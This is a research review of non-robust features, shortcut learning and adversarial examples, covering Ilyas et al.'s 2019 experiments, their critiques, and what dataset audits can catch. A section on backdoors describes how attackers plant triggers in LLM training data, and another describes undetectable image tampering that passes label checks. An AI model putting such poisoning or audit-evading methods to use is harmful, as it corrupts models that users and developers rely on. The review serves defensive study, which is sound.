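# Non-robust features learned from ordinary training data, and whether dataset audits can find them

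## What is a non-robust feature, and how does it differ from a backdoor?

A non-robust feature is a pattern in data that helps a machine-learning model give the right answer on ordinary inputs, but that a very small change to the input can reverse. The term comes from research on image classifiers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) used it to explain why changes too faint for a person to see can make an accurate classifier fail. Models learn these patterns from ordinary training data that nobody has tampered with. Language models learn comparable habits. If a phrase happened to accompany one kind of answer in training, the model can later respond to that phrase with the same kind of answer where it makes no sense. Developers would like to catch these patterns before training by examining the data, which is called a dataset audit.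 Whether an audit can work depends largely on which kind of pattern it has to find.

### How a classifier learns from examples

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. Instead of writing the sorting rule themselves, its developers collect examples, each an input paired with the right answer (a photograph and the label "cat", say), and run a procedure that gradually adjusts the program's internal numbers until its predictions match most of the labels. They also hold some examples back to test the classifier afterwards. Because the held-back examples come from the same source as the others, a good score shows that the classifier has found some rule that works across that source, but not which rule it has found.

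In a toy example from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on held-out pictures but no better than guessing once the shapes moved elsewhere, because it had learned location instead of shape. Both features predicted the label equally well in the training pictures, and only the people who set the task preferred shape.

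A feature is any property of an input, such as location or shape, that a model computes and can use for its output, whether or not people have a word for it. Ilyas and colleagues remark that a tail or a pair of ears is no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive pattern.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a model makes a mistake a person would not. A common method for images calculates whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the classifier's error, then shifts every pixel slightly in that direction. The picture looks the same, but the prediction changes. Physical objects can have the same effect. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, mentions stop signs that classifiers mistook for speed limit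 signs.

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues set out their definitions for the simplest case, a choice between two classes. Each input x has a label y, which is +1 for one class and −1 for the other. A feature f is a function that turns x into a number, on a scale where its average over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. Whenever f(x) and y have the same sign, the product y·f(x) is positive. The feature is useful if that product is clearly positive on average:

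E[ y·f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

Now let an opponent add a change δ to x, within a stated set of allowed changes Δ(x). For images the limit might be that no pixel's brightness moves by more than a few steps. The feature is robustly useful if the average stays positive even when the opponent picks the worst allowed change for every single input:

E[ inf over δ in Δ(x) of y·f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

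A feature that meets the first condition and fails this one is useful but non-robust. Suppose a "furriness" feature scores 0.6 on average, and the worst allowed change lowers that to 0.5. The feature still points to the right class. Suppose also that a faint texture scores 0.4, and the worst allowed change lowers that by 0.9. The texture then scores −0.5 and points to the wrong class.

*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) shows that when a feature is a weighted sum of pixels, its average usefulness under the worst allowed change to each input equals its ordinary usefulness, E[y·f(x)], minus a penalty, ε‖a‖*/‖a‖_Σ, where ε is the size of the allowed change and a is the list of weights. The fraction compares how far a change to the input can push the feature with how much the feature varies across natural images, so the penalty is large for a feature that relies on differences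 that are faint in real pictures. Goh then examined such features for telling trucks from frogs in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The fine-grained features were less robust and less useful, and no single feature was both strongly predictive and fragile. Goh obtained a feature that was both only by adding many weak, fragile ones together.

Goh also found a flaw in the definition, which is best treated as provisional. A mixture of a robust, useful feature and a fragile, useless one counts as useful and non-robust, although its usefulness comes from one component and its fragility from the other. Ilyas and colleagues agreed that their definitions allow such mixtures, but replied that their experiments rule out the mixtures as the explanation for their results.

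Whether a feature is robust also depends on Δ(x), which people choose. A feature that withstands faint noise may not withstand a rotation. Ordinary training rewards a classifier for using any correlation with the label, whether or not it is robust. The standard remedy is adversarial training, which trains the model on inputs altered to cause errors so that it learns to withstand such changes.

### Cues that fail without an attacker

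Many patterns mislead models even when no attacker is involved. Geirhos and colleagues describe classifiers that recognise cows on grass but miss them on a beach, because they had learned to use grass as evidence of a cow. A network that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and combined that with the hospital's pneumonia rate. It did badly on scans from new hospitals.

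The literature calls these patterns shortcuts, spurious correlations or artifacts. This report uses "incidental cue" for all of them, meaning a pattern that accompanies some behaviour in the training data without the developers intending it, and that misleads the model when that correlation fails. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines the problem formally by splitting the input into a core part and a spurious part. The spurious part carries information about the answer that the core part lacks, but only in the training data, and no such information once the model is in use. Shortcut learning means that the model relies on the spurious part anyway.

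This definition involves two sets of conditions, training and use, and no adversary, whereas the definition of a non-robust feature involves an adversary and only one set of conditions. Newer models still rely on incidental cues. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collected 124 of these cues from the errors of models that process both images and text. In one error, a model labelled a person walking with ski poles as skiing.

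### Where the two notions overlap

Some authors treat non-robust and spurious features as the same thing. *Causal Feature Selection for Responsible Machine Learning* (2024) writes of "non-robust features, a.k.a. spurious features". The two do overlap, since a faint artifact that exists only in one dataset would be both fragile and incidental, and Geirhos and colleagues regard adversarial examples as at least partly a result of shortcut learning. But *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) points out that a non-robust feature may also respond to a small part of something meaningful, such as a cat's whiskers. Whiskers indicate a cat wherever the photograph comes from, so a classifier's response to them can be easy to flip without being incidental.

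Conversely, an incidental cue, such as an image background, may not be simply a non-robust feature. In the test dataset Waterbirds, 95% of the training pictures put water birds over water and land birds over land, so the background is an incidental cue by construction. Adversarial training should weaken a model's reliance on non-robust features, but Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, compared twenty adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones and mostly found greater reliance on backgrounds. The largest contrast they reported was on another dataset, ImageNet-9. When they replaced backgrounds typical of an object's class with random ones, an ordinary network lost 9.7% of its accuracy, while the same design after adversarial training lost 18.9%.

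They argue that an attacker who can change an image only by a fixed total amount must spread that change more thinly when the classifier uses both the bird and the lake than when it uses the bird alone. In a further experiment, they gave photographs a slight red or green tint that correlated with the class. The stronger this cue was, the better the network resisted attack, as long as the tint still matched the class in the test.

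The effect can reverse. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, found that training on altered inputs can reduce reliance on a misleading correlation when the correlation is only moderate and the limit on alterations applies to each input value separately. They used linear classifiers and synthetic data, so their result is better evidence of when the trade-off can reverse than of how often it does in real networks.

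In text, the classic example comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. To build the datasets, crowd workers read a sentence and wrote new ones of each type. The quickest way to contradict a sentence is to negate it, so words like "nobody" and "never" became signs of contradiction. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier that saw only the sentence the worker had written. It still labeled 67% of examples correctly on one dataset, SNLI, where always guessing the most common label gets 34%. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) found that the words "nobody is" appeared in SNLI only with the label contradiction. Counterexamples are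 also scarce in the related MultiNLI dataset. Of 206,175 training examples, *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) counts 1,521 in which a sentence with a negation word follows from the sentence it is paired with.

A cue like that is also easy to flip. If "A boy is in a pool" becomes "There is no doubt that a boy is in a pool", a model that relies on negation words may answer "contradiction", though the meaning has hardly changed. (Text has no equivalent of a limit on pixel changes, so someone has to decide which edits count as small.) Other textual cues are much more robust to edits. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 answered "Is 5+8=13?" by calling the sum incorrect and then giving 13 as the correct answer. The researchers looked for many such misplaced habits in several models, reworded each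 offending prompt twenty times, and found that the failure rate dropped only slightly. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes a cue that survived even edits that destroyed the meaning. A model that had learned to link a sentence pattern with questions about countries answered "France" to the nonsense string "Quickly sit Paris clouded?".

### Backdoors, label errors and noise

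A backdoor is a trigger that someone planted in the training data to control the model later. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) describes an attacker who picks a trigger, such as a word, a random string or a writing style, inserts it into some inputs, and pairs those inputs with the response the attacker wants. The model trains on the clean and poisoned examples together, then behaves normally until the trigger appears. The attacker may not need many poisoned examples. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number required stayed almost the same as models grew from 600 million to 13 billion parameters and their training data grew with them.

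*Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) describes a backdoor attack as the insertion of specially designed spurious patterns. A network can learn such a pattern much as it learns to associate grass with cows. Unlike an incidental cue, a backdoor trigger was chosen by someone who knows how to use it and who left a batch of examples in the training data that do not belong there. Searching for a backdoor means looking for that batch, which does not exist in data that nobody has tampered with. Security frameworks also tend not to cover incidental cues. Vassilev and colleagues, for example, expressly exclude flaws that cause failures outside adversarial use.

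Label errors are simpler, because a careful reader can correct a dog photograph labeled "cat" without looking at any other example. Random noise can also mislead a model, when the model learns accidents of its particular training examples. Geirhos and colleagues call these overfitting features. Testing on held-out examples exposes them, because the accidents do not recur there. Non-robust features and incidental cues do recur, so the test does not expose them, and they even raise the score.

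A model can learn a non-robust feature even if every training example is correct. Gururangan and colleagues stress that the artifacts in the datasets they studied "do not render any particular example incorrect"; the problem is how the examples are distributed. Deleting examples does not easily fix this. Removing every contradiction that contains the word "no" would make "no" a sign of the other two labels.

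### What an audit of a language model's data could look at

Pretraining on an enormous body of text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, in stages that *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describe similarly. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from example requests with good responses. Preference training uses preference data, which are pairs of responses to the same prompt with one marked as better. Developers either train a separate reward model on these pairs and use its scores to steer the language model, or train the language model on the pairs directly, a method called direct preference optimisation. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for good outputs, using either the reward model's score or, in mathematics and programming, an automatic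 check of the answer. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) reports that OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, used 939,000 examples for fine-tuning, 378,000 for preference training and 29,900 for reinforcement learning with checkable answers.

These collections combine many datasets of very different sizes. Olmo 3's fine-tuning data contain 2.1 million examples, and the breakdown in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) lists sets ranging from 69 examples to 302,406 chat conversations. The developers also alter the data they gather. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), they replaced answers from older OpenAI models with answers from GPT-4.1.

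An auditor can therefore read single examples or examine the dataset as a whole. Reading single examples can reveal wrong answers and harmful text, but finding a skewed distribution requires checking across the dataset whether a label becomes more or less common when some property is present. *UNMASK* (2026) defines a spurious correlation this way, as a label y and an attribute a for which P(Y = y | A = a) differs from P(Y = y). This check works only for properties that somebody has thought to count or that a search method proposes, and some of the image patterns that networks use are almost invisible to people.

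Auditing each dataset separately can miss cues that arise only when datasets are mixed. Murray and colleagues imagine a dataset of programming questions written in unusually formal language. Within that dataset, formality distinguishes nothing because every request is for code. If casual conversations from elsewhere are added, formal wording becomes a signal to write code. Even reading the data may not reveal a problem. The datasets in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) read like ordinary post-training data but changed the models' behaviour in ways their content did not suggest. *UNMASK* notes that a trained model may rely on only some of the correlations available in its data. An audit of the data alone can therefore identify candidate cues, but a trained model is needed to determine which of them matter.

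## What shows that ordinary datasets contain non-robust features?

The main evidence comes from experiments on image datasets. Researchers edit a training set so that only some of its features still predict the label, train a new classifier on the edited images, and test it on unedited photographs. If the classifier does well, the remaining features must be predictive in ordinary photographs too. Ilyas and colleagues ran the first experiments of this kind in 2019 and introduced the idea that non-robust features are a property of datasets. Until then, most researchers had treated adversarial examples as aberrations caused by overfitting or by the large number of pixels in an image.

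They worked mainly with CIFAR-10, a dataset of photographs in ten classes, so guessing gets 10% right. They measured the size of an alteration as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every colour value. With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, their usual limit was 0.5. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, a change of that size moves each value by a little over two of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest.

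### Rebuilding images from what a robust model uses

The first experiment tried to strip the non-robust features out of a dataset. Ilyas and colleagues began with a classifier that had gone through adversarial training, and looked at its last layer before the decision. Call the values in that layer g(x) for an image x. To rebuild a picture of a frog, they took another training image at random and adjusted its pixels, over 1,000 steps, until the classifier's internal values came close to those for the frog:

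minimise ‖g(x_r) − g(x)‖ over the rebuilt image x_r

The rebuilt image kept the label "frog". They had picked the starting image without regard to the label, so anything left over from it should not help to predict "frog". This assumes that the adjustment does not change the features that the robust classifier ignores, and nobody can check that assumption directly.

They then trained new classifiers on the rebuilt images in the ordinary way, without attacks. As a control, they repeated the procedure using internal values from an ordinary classifier.

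| Training | Untouched test images | Attack of size 0.25 | Attack of size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt from the robust classifier | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt from an ordinary classifier | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |

The control shows that rebuilding the images does not by itself make a classifier robust. The results also held when the new network had a different architecture from the old one, so the rebuilt images did not just encode the old network's internal values.

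Even so, the classifier trained on robust images was far less robust than an adversarially trained one. Some of its robustness did not carry over from the rebuilt images to ordinary photographs. Under attacks of size 0.25, it correctly classified 77.3% of its own training images, 62.5% of new images rebuilt in the same way, and 48.3% of ordinary test photographs.

### Training on images that look mislabeled

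The second experiment went the other way and tried to leave only non-robust features as a guide to the right answer. Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier C, picked a wrong class t for each training image, and altered the image within the limit ε so as to make C's error on t as small as possible:

x_adv = the image x′ that minimises L_C(x′, t), with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

They then relabeled the altered image as t. To a person, the new training set looks like almost unchanged photographs, all with wrong labels. They trained a new classifier on this set and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

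They chose the wrong class either at random for each image or by a fixed rule that moved every class to the next one on the list, so that all birds were labeled "cat" and all deer were labeled "dog". They repeated both versions of the experiment on a subset of ImageNet, a larger photograph collection, with its categories grouped into nine classes.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|
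| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed wrong labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The CIFAR-10 figures are easier to interpret than the ImageNet ones. In the ImageNet subset, 118 of the 203 categories are dogs, so a classifier that always answered "dog" might already do fairly well. On CIFAR-10, a classifier trained on data in which every label looks wrong reached 43.7% accuracy, more than four times chance.

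### Why the choice of wrong label matters

In the random version, a network could learn only from robust features and still do well on normal photographs, because the alterations can make those features slightly correlated with the labels. Suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an alteration can move it by 0.1. With random labels, the feature starts out unrelated to the label. The alteration then pushes it slightly towards whichever label the image received, so its average agreement with the label rises from 0 to 0.1.

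The fixed version closes the loophole. If every cat is relabeled "dog" and every dog "cat", the robust feature's agreement with the new label starts at −1, and the alteration can raise it only to −0.9. A network that relies on the feature learns to associate it with the wrong class, so it gets the test photographs wrong.

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) measured how much the loophole contributes. Goh took ten features from a robust linear classifier, simple enough that they can be proved to withstand alterations of size 0.25, and trained a new linear classifier on the altered images using only those features. With random labels, it got 23.5% of the CIFAR-10 test set right. This is a lower bound on the loophole's contribution, because more complicated robust features could add to it. Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, which appears to be the ImageNet result; the CIFAR-10 total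 is 63.3%. With fixed labels, the same classifier got 6.8%, which is below chance. Robust features therefore account for part of the random-label result, perhaps a large part, but Goh found no such contribution to the fixed-label result.

As a further control for the fixed version, Ilyas and colleagues scored the new network against both the true labels and the shifted labels it had trained on. It matched the true labels 43.7% of the time and the shifted ones 16.2%. The visible shapes and faint patterns in the training images had pointed to different classes, and the network had mostly followed the faint patterns. When the researchers instead made the alterations with a robust classifier, which small changes rarely fool, the new network matched the true labels only 5.8% of the time and the shifted ones 65.5%. Without strong non-robust features to learn from, it had learned to associate the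 visible shapes with the shifted labels.

The fixed version also rules out the mixed features that Goh had raised as a flaw in the definition. An attack on such a mixture would reverse only its useless part. The useful part would still indicate the old class but would now have the wrong label, so a network trained on it would fail on normal photographs.

The feature that Goh made by adding up many weak, fragile ones is closer to what Ilyas and colleagues meant by a non-robust feature. If a hundred uncorrelated features each have a correlation of 0.05 with the label, their sum, rescaled to a variance of 1, has a correlation of 0.5, because the signal grows with the number of features and the noise only with its square root. The sum is still fragile, since an attacker can change all its parts at once.

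### Errors that teach and errors that do not

The journal Distill invited several researchers to test the paper and published their comments and the replies. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, both sceptical at first, independently rebuilt the mislabeled-image experiment and got it to work. No attempt at replication failed, and the disagreement was about what the results mean.

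Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, got a similar effect without altering any images. Wallace trained a network briefly, until it classified 63.1% of test images correctly, then used it to label all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained only on those images and their wrong labels classified 49.7% of the normal test images correctly. In a variant, a network trained to read handwritten digits labelled pictures of clothing as digits. A second network trained on those pictures and labels recognised 91% of real handwritten digits.

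Wallace concluded that these experiments, like the original one, are a form of distillation, in which a new model learns to imitate an old one's outputs. The wrong labels contain information about the network that produced them. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accepting this description but not the objection it implies. If the old network had been responding to accidents of its own training, imitating it would not help the new one classify new photographs. A network that mistakes a horse on grass for a frog has learned that green backgrounds go with frogs, which is often true, and its wrong label passes that association on to the new model. The reply is convincing on this point, but Wallace's result shows that learning from apparently wrong labels is not unique to adversarial examples.

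*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) raised the sharper challenge. An adversarial example made for one classifier often fools others that were trained separately. Ilyas and colleagues had argued that this happens because the classifiers learn the same non-robust features from the same kind of data. In support, they trained five network designs on the fixed-label images. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by adversarial examples made for the original classifier.

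Nakkiran set out to make adversarial examples that fool one classifier and no other. The ordinary method changes an image in whatever direction most reduces the classifier's loss on the wrong class. To get a dog classified as a plane, it may tint the picture blue, because planes usually appear against the sky. Nakkiran added the requirement that ten other networks, trained on the same data from different random starting points, still classify the image as a dog. The resulting examples fooled the intended classifier 99.3% of the time, but caused the same error in a newly trained one only 1.7% of the time. With the ordinary method, these rates were 99.9% and 82.5%.

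Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-label experiment with both kinds of adversarial example. A network trained on the ordinary kind reached 33.2% accuracy on normal photographs. A network trained on the new kind reached only 2.8%, and its answers matched the shifted labels 70.8% of the time, for example by calling a bird a cat. By the standard of the original experiment, the new adversarial examples contain no useful features, and Nakkiran calls them bugs.

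Nakkiran showed the same effect with synthetic images. He generated all-black and all-white images, added slight pixel noise and gave 10% of them the wrong label. A simple classifier can still tell such images apart after changes of 0.9 per pixel, on a scale from −1 to +1. A neural network was also robust after one pass through the data, before it had memorised anything. But after it had trained long enough to memorise the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 per pixel was enough to change its prediction on almost every test image.

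Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had meant to claim only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so removing the bugs from a network would not make it robust. They also thought Nakkiran's result supported their account, because the examples that did not transfer to other networks were also the ones from which a new network learned nothing.

Neither cause is ruled out, then, but the reply does not address another of Nakkiran's results. When Nakkiran limited the change to each colour value separately instead of the total change, the network trained on ordinary adversarial examples matched the true labels of normal photographs 23.7% of the time and the shifted labels 40.4% of the time. It still did better than chance on the true labels, but this time it relied more on the visible content. A network can therefore learn from non-robust features in either set-up, but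 whether it relies more on them than on robust features depends on the set-up.

### Other ways of learning

All of these experiments trained networks to predict labels. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (NeurIPS 2023), Li, Wang and colleagues asked whether the same features help when a network learns in other ways. They proposed a stricter standard that counts a feature as truly useful only if it remains useful across several learning methods.

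They used the 2019 procedure to make robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, then trained networks on each version by four methods. One was ordinary training on labels, and the other three used images without labels: contrastive learning, in which the network learns to match two altered views of one picture; masked modelling, in which it fills in hidden patches; and diffusion, in which it removes added noise. They then trained a linear classifier on top of each network and tested it on normal photographs. They divided each score by the score the same method achieves when it learns from the original images, so 1 means no loss.

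| Images | Labels | Contrastive | Masked | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, robust | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| CIFAR-10, non-robust | 0.91 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, robust | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, non-robust | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one method of learning, much like a meaningless backdoor pattern. Consistent with this, adversarial examples transferred well between three network designs that had all learned from labels, but poorly between networks that had learned by different methods.

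However, the patterns could still predict the label despite these scores. A non-robust image still looks like the unrelated photograph it was made from. Learning to fill in missing patches depends much more on representing what is plainly visible than on representing a faint pattern on top of it. If the network discards the pattern, the linear classifier cannot use it, however well it predicts the label. On this reading, the experiment measures which patterns each method picks up. That is still a substantial correction to the 2019 account, because it means that the dataset alone does not determine which non-robust features a network will have.

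Li and colleagues also retested the first 2019 experiment, training a network on images rebuilt from a robust classifier and testing it with AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks. The network kept 15.7% accuracy against the older kind of attack at size 0.5, roughly in line with the original 21.9%, and 3.7% against AutoAttack. Weak testing therefore accounted for much of the robustness that ordinary training had seemed to draw from the rebuilt images.

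*Non-Robust Features are Not Always Useful in One-Class Classification* (Lau, Wang and colleagues, 2024) raises a different doubt. A one-class classifier learns to recognise one kind of thing and reject everything else, including kinds absent from its training data. To build one that detected drones, the researchers took three small networks already trained on ImageNet, added a trainable final stage, and trained it on 328 pictures of drones and as many of birds and airliners. They then altered the images towards random labels, as in the 2019 experiment, and trained new classifiers on the altered images.

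With two of the networks, the new classifiers were almost perfect on additional altered images. With the third, EfficientNetB0, they scored 0.50, which is chance level on the measure used. Lau and colleagues infer that networks sometimes learn features that are both fragile and useless. This is weak evidence against the 2019 claim because the alterations could move each colour value by a quarter or half of its full range, which is clearly visible. At a more usual limit of 4/255, the classifiers based on EfficientNetB0 also did better than chance. The near-perfect scores also give the claim little support, since the same classifiers performed at about chance on unaltered images when the alterations had been largest.

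### Sorting adversarial examples with an ensemble

Nakkiran showed that bugs exist, but not how often ordinary attacks exploit them. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues published a way to estimate this in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (January 2026). They train four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting points and average their predictions. An alteration that exploits a pattern networks generally learn from the data should also change this average, while one that exploits a quirk of one network should hardly change it.

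For an original image x_src and its altered version x_adv, they compute

JS_Δ = JS( f̃(x_src), f̃(x_adv) ) / ρ

where f̃ is the copies' average prediction, JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance (a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are), and ρ is the typical distance between two ordinary images from the classes concerned. A value of 1 means that, to the copies, the image has changed as much as if someone had swapped it for a picture of the other class. A value near 0 indicates a bug.

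They checked the measure in two ways. With fixed labels, training on examples built not to change the copies' predictions gave 7.8% accuracy on normal photographs, compared with 33.4% for ordinary adversarial examples, which confirms both Nakkiran's finding and the original one. They also applied a random flip, crop, small rotation or change of colour. The network then classified about 86% of the bugs correctly again, while 95% of ordinary adversarial examples still fooled it.

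For a standard network on CIFAR-10, the share of adversarial examples that were bugs depended on the size of the attack, which is the most it could change any one colour value. In the table, an example counts as a bug if its score is below 0.10.

| Largest change per colour value | Accuracy left under attack | Bugs among successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
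| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

Attacks with very small perturbations succeed mostly through bugs, but at a perturbation size of 8/255, which is common in research, almost every successful attack exploits a pattern that the other copies also respond to.

Results from sharpness-aware minimisation give further reason to think that the two weaknesses are distinct. This training method looks for a solution where small changes to the network's internal numbers do not raise the error. It cut the share of bugs at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%, but the average alteration needed to shift the copies' predictions stayed at 0.38, whereas adversarial training raised it to 1.61. So training can remove many of the bugs while leaving the non-robust features as fragile as before, much as the original authors argued in 2019.

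Crawford and colleagues also argue that rebuilt images gave disappointing results because a robust feature can consist of many fragile ones, so an image that preserves the robust feature also preserves the fragile ones. In their replication, a network trained on rebuilt images kept 2.0% accuracy under attacks of 8/255, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. Fewer than a tenth of the successful attacks on it were bugs, so the network had apparently learned non-robust features again from images meant to contain none. When they used this network to rebuild the images a second time, the new images looked like those rebuilt with an ordinary classifier. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* had similarly argued that robust and non-robust features rely on the same underlying patterns. If so, nobody can remove non-robust features from a dataset just by keeping the robust ones.

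The measure treats whatever several copies of one design have in common as a property of the data, but some of what they share may come from the design or the training procedure. Crawford and colleagues themselves caution that the measure may not work where training runs differ widely, and that bugs and features probably lie on a continuum.

### Medical images

Most of this evidence comes from a few collections of everyday photographs. But Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the mislabeled-image experiment on five medical datasets, including tissue slides, chest X-rays and CT scans, in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*. They altered correctly classified images towards random wrong classes, changing each pixel value by at most 4/255, and trained new networks on the altered images.

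All five networks did clearly better than chance on normal images. The score was 59.2% on tissue slides, compared with 11% for guessing, and 81.6% on pneumonia X-rays, compared with 50% for guessing. Because the experiment used only random labels, some of this improvement over chance may come from the leakage that Goh measured. We can't tell how much without a fixed-label version.

Mouton and colleagues also compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones, on clean images and on images with added noise, blur, compression and similar damage.

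| Dataset and training | Clean images | Damaged images |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides, ordinary | 88.6% | 24.9% |
| Tissue slides, adversarial | 76.1% | 45.8% |
| Retinal scans, ordinary | 82.9% | 27.7% |
| Retinal scans, adversarial | 72.6% | 60.9% |

The adversarially trained networks did better on damaged images in four of the five datasets, all except the pneumonia X-rays. The paper interprets this result as showing both the drawback and the benefit of giving up non-robust features. But adversarial training changes more about a network than its choice of features, so other changes may explain part of the difference. The experiments also did not include training on damaged images, which might have narrowed the gap, or any images from other hospitals. Still, the comparison suggests that some patterns an attacker can reverse also fail under ordinary image damage.

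### How far the features are "in the data"

The fixed-label experiment is still the best evidence for the claim. Networks trained on images whose visible content pointed to the wrong class later classified untouched photographs correctly far more often than chance. Goh, Nakkiran and Crawford's group all reproduced the effect. Overfitting cannot explain this accuracy, so the networks must have learned something that also correlates with the right class in normal photographs.

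The meaning of "in the data" is less simple. Nakkiran objects that the formal definition of a non-robust feature makes the claim trivial, because for any robust feature one can construct a fragile one that agrees with it on every real image and fails only on images very close to them. By that definition, every dataset contains non-robust features. The claim is informative only if it concerns the features that training actually finds, and those depend on the learner as well as the dataset. Engstrom and colleagues concede that a predictive, fragile pattern may be present in a dataset and yet be learnable only by certain network designs. Li's results suggest that the learning method matters too. The converse claim, that a dataset with only robust features would produce a robust network, has held up much less well, since the small amount of robustness seen in 2019 nearly disappears under stronger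 attacks.

Little of this is visible to someone auditing a dataset. Nakkiran pointed out a consequence of the fixed-label result that follows from renaming the classes. Suppose someone alters every CIFAR-10 training image slightly towards the next class but leaves all the labels correct. A network trained on those images should then make errors such as calling cats birds and dogs deer on about 43.7% of normal photographs, yet a person who checked every training image against its label would find nothing wrong. This would be deliberate tampering, but it works by rearranging patterns that the dataset already contained.

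## Why do networks learn non-robust features, and how are they stored?

Ordinary training favours whatever gives the most correct answers on ordinary inputs, which can be a sum of many weak, fragile features like the one Goh built. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes an artificial dataset in which such a sum is more accurate than a single robust feature. The dataset is simple enough to work out the accuracies by hand.

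### Many weak clues against one strong clue

Each input in their dataset has a label y, either +1 or −1, and d + 1 features:

x₁ = y with probability 0.95, and −y otherwise

x₂, …, x_{d+1} = random numbers from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1

When d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 features keeps the mean at 0.03 in the label's direction but shrinks the standard deviation to 1/√10,000 = 0.01. The mean is then three standard deviations from zero on the correct side, so the sign of the average matches the label 99.87% of the time.

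Suppose an attacker can shift every feature by up to 0.06. The strong feature stays close to +1 or −1. The shift is tiny compared with the normal spread of any single weak feature, but it can move the average of the weak features from 0.03 to −0.03, which is three standard deviations on the wrong side of zero.

| Classifier | Ordinary inputs | Inputs shifted by 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong feature alone | 95% | 95% |
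| Average of the weak features | 99.87% | 0.13% |
| Best combination for ordinary inputs | 99.95% | about 0.5% |

The best combination gives the strong feature a weight of 2.9, while the weak features together contribute 18 on average, so the weak features nearly always determine the answer. Training that counts only ordinary errors therefore favors this combination.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that the conflict applies to every classifier. If a classifier gets a fraction δ of ordinary inputs wrong, it gets at most a fraction 19δ right under this attack. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy therefore keeps at most 19%, and one with 96% keeps at most 76%. The limit comes from inputs whose strong feature is +1 while the weak features lean towards −1. Without an attacker, these inputs come from class −1 and make up the 5% of that class in which the strong feature is wrong. But an attacker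 can make 95% of class +1 look exactly the same. The classifier has to give both groups the same answer, and the second group is 19 times as large. More training data would not help, because the conflict is a property of the distribution.

Adversarial training makes the classifier rely on the strong feature. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, for a standard type of linear classifier and weak features slightly stronger than in the example, ordinary training gives over 99% accuracy on ordinary inputs and under 1% under attack, while adversarial training gives 95% on both. The adversarially trained classifier loses almost five points of ordinary accuracy because it stops relying on the weak features, which do predict the label.

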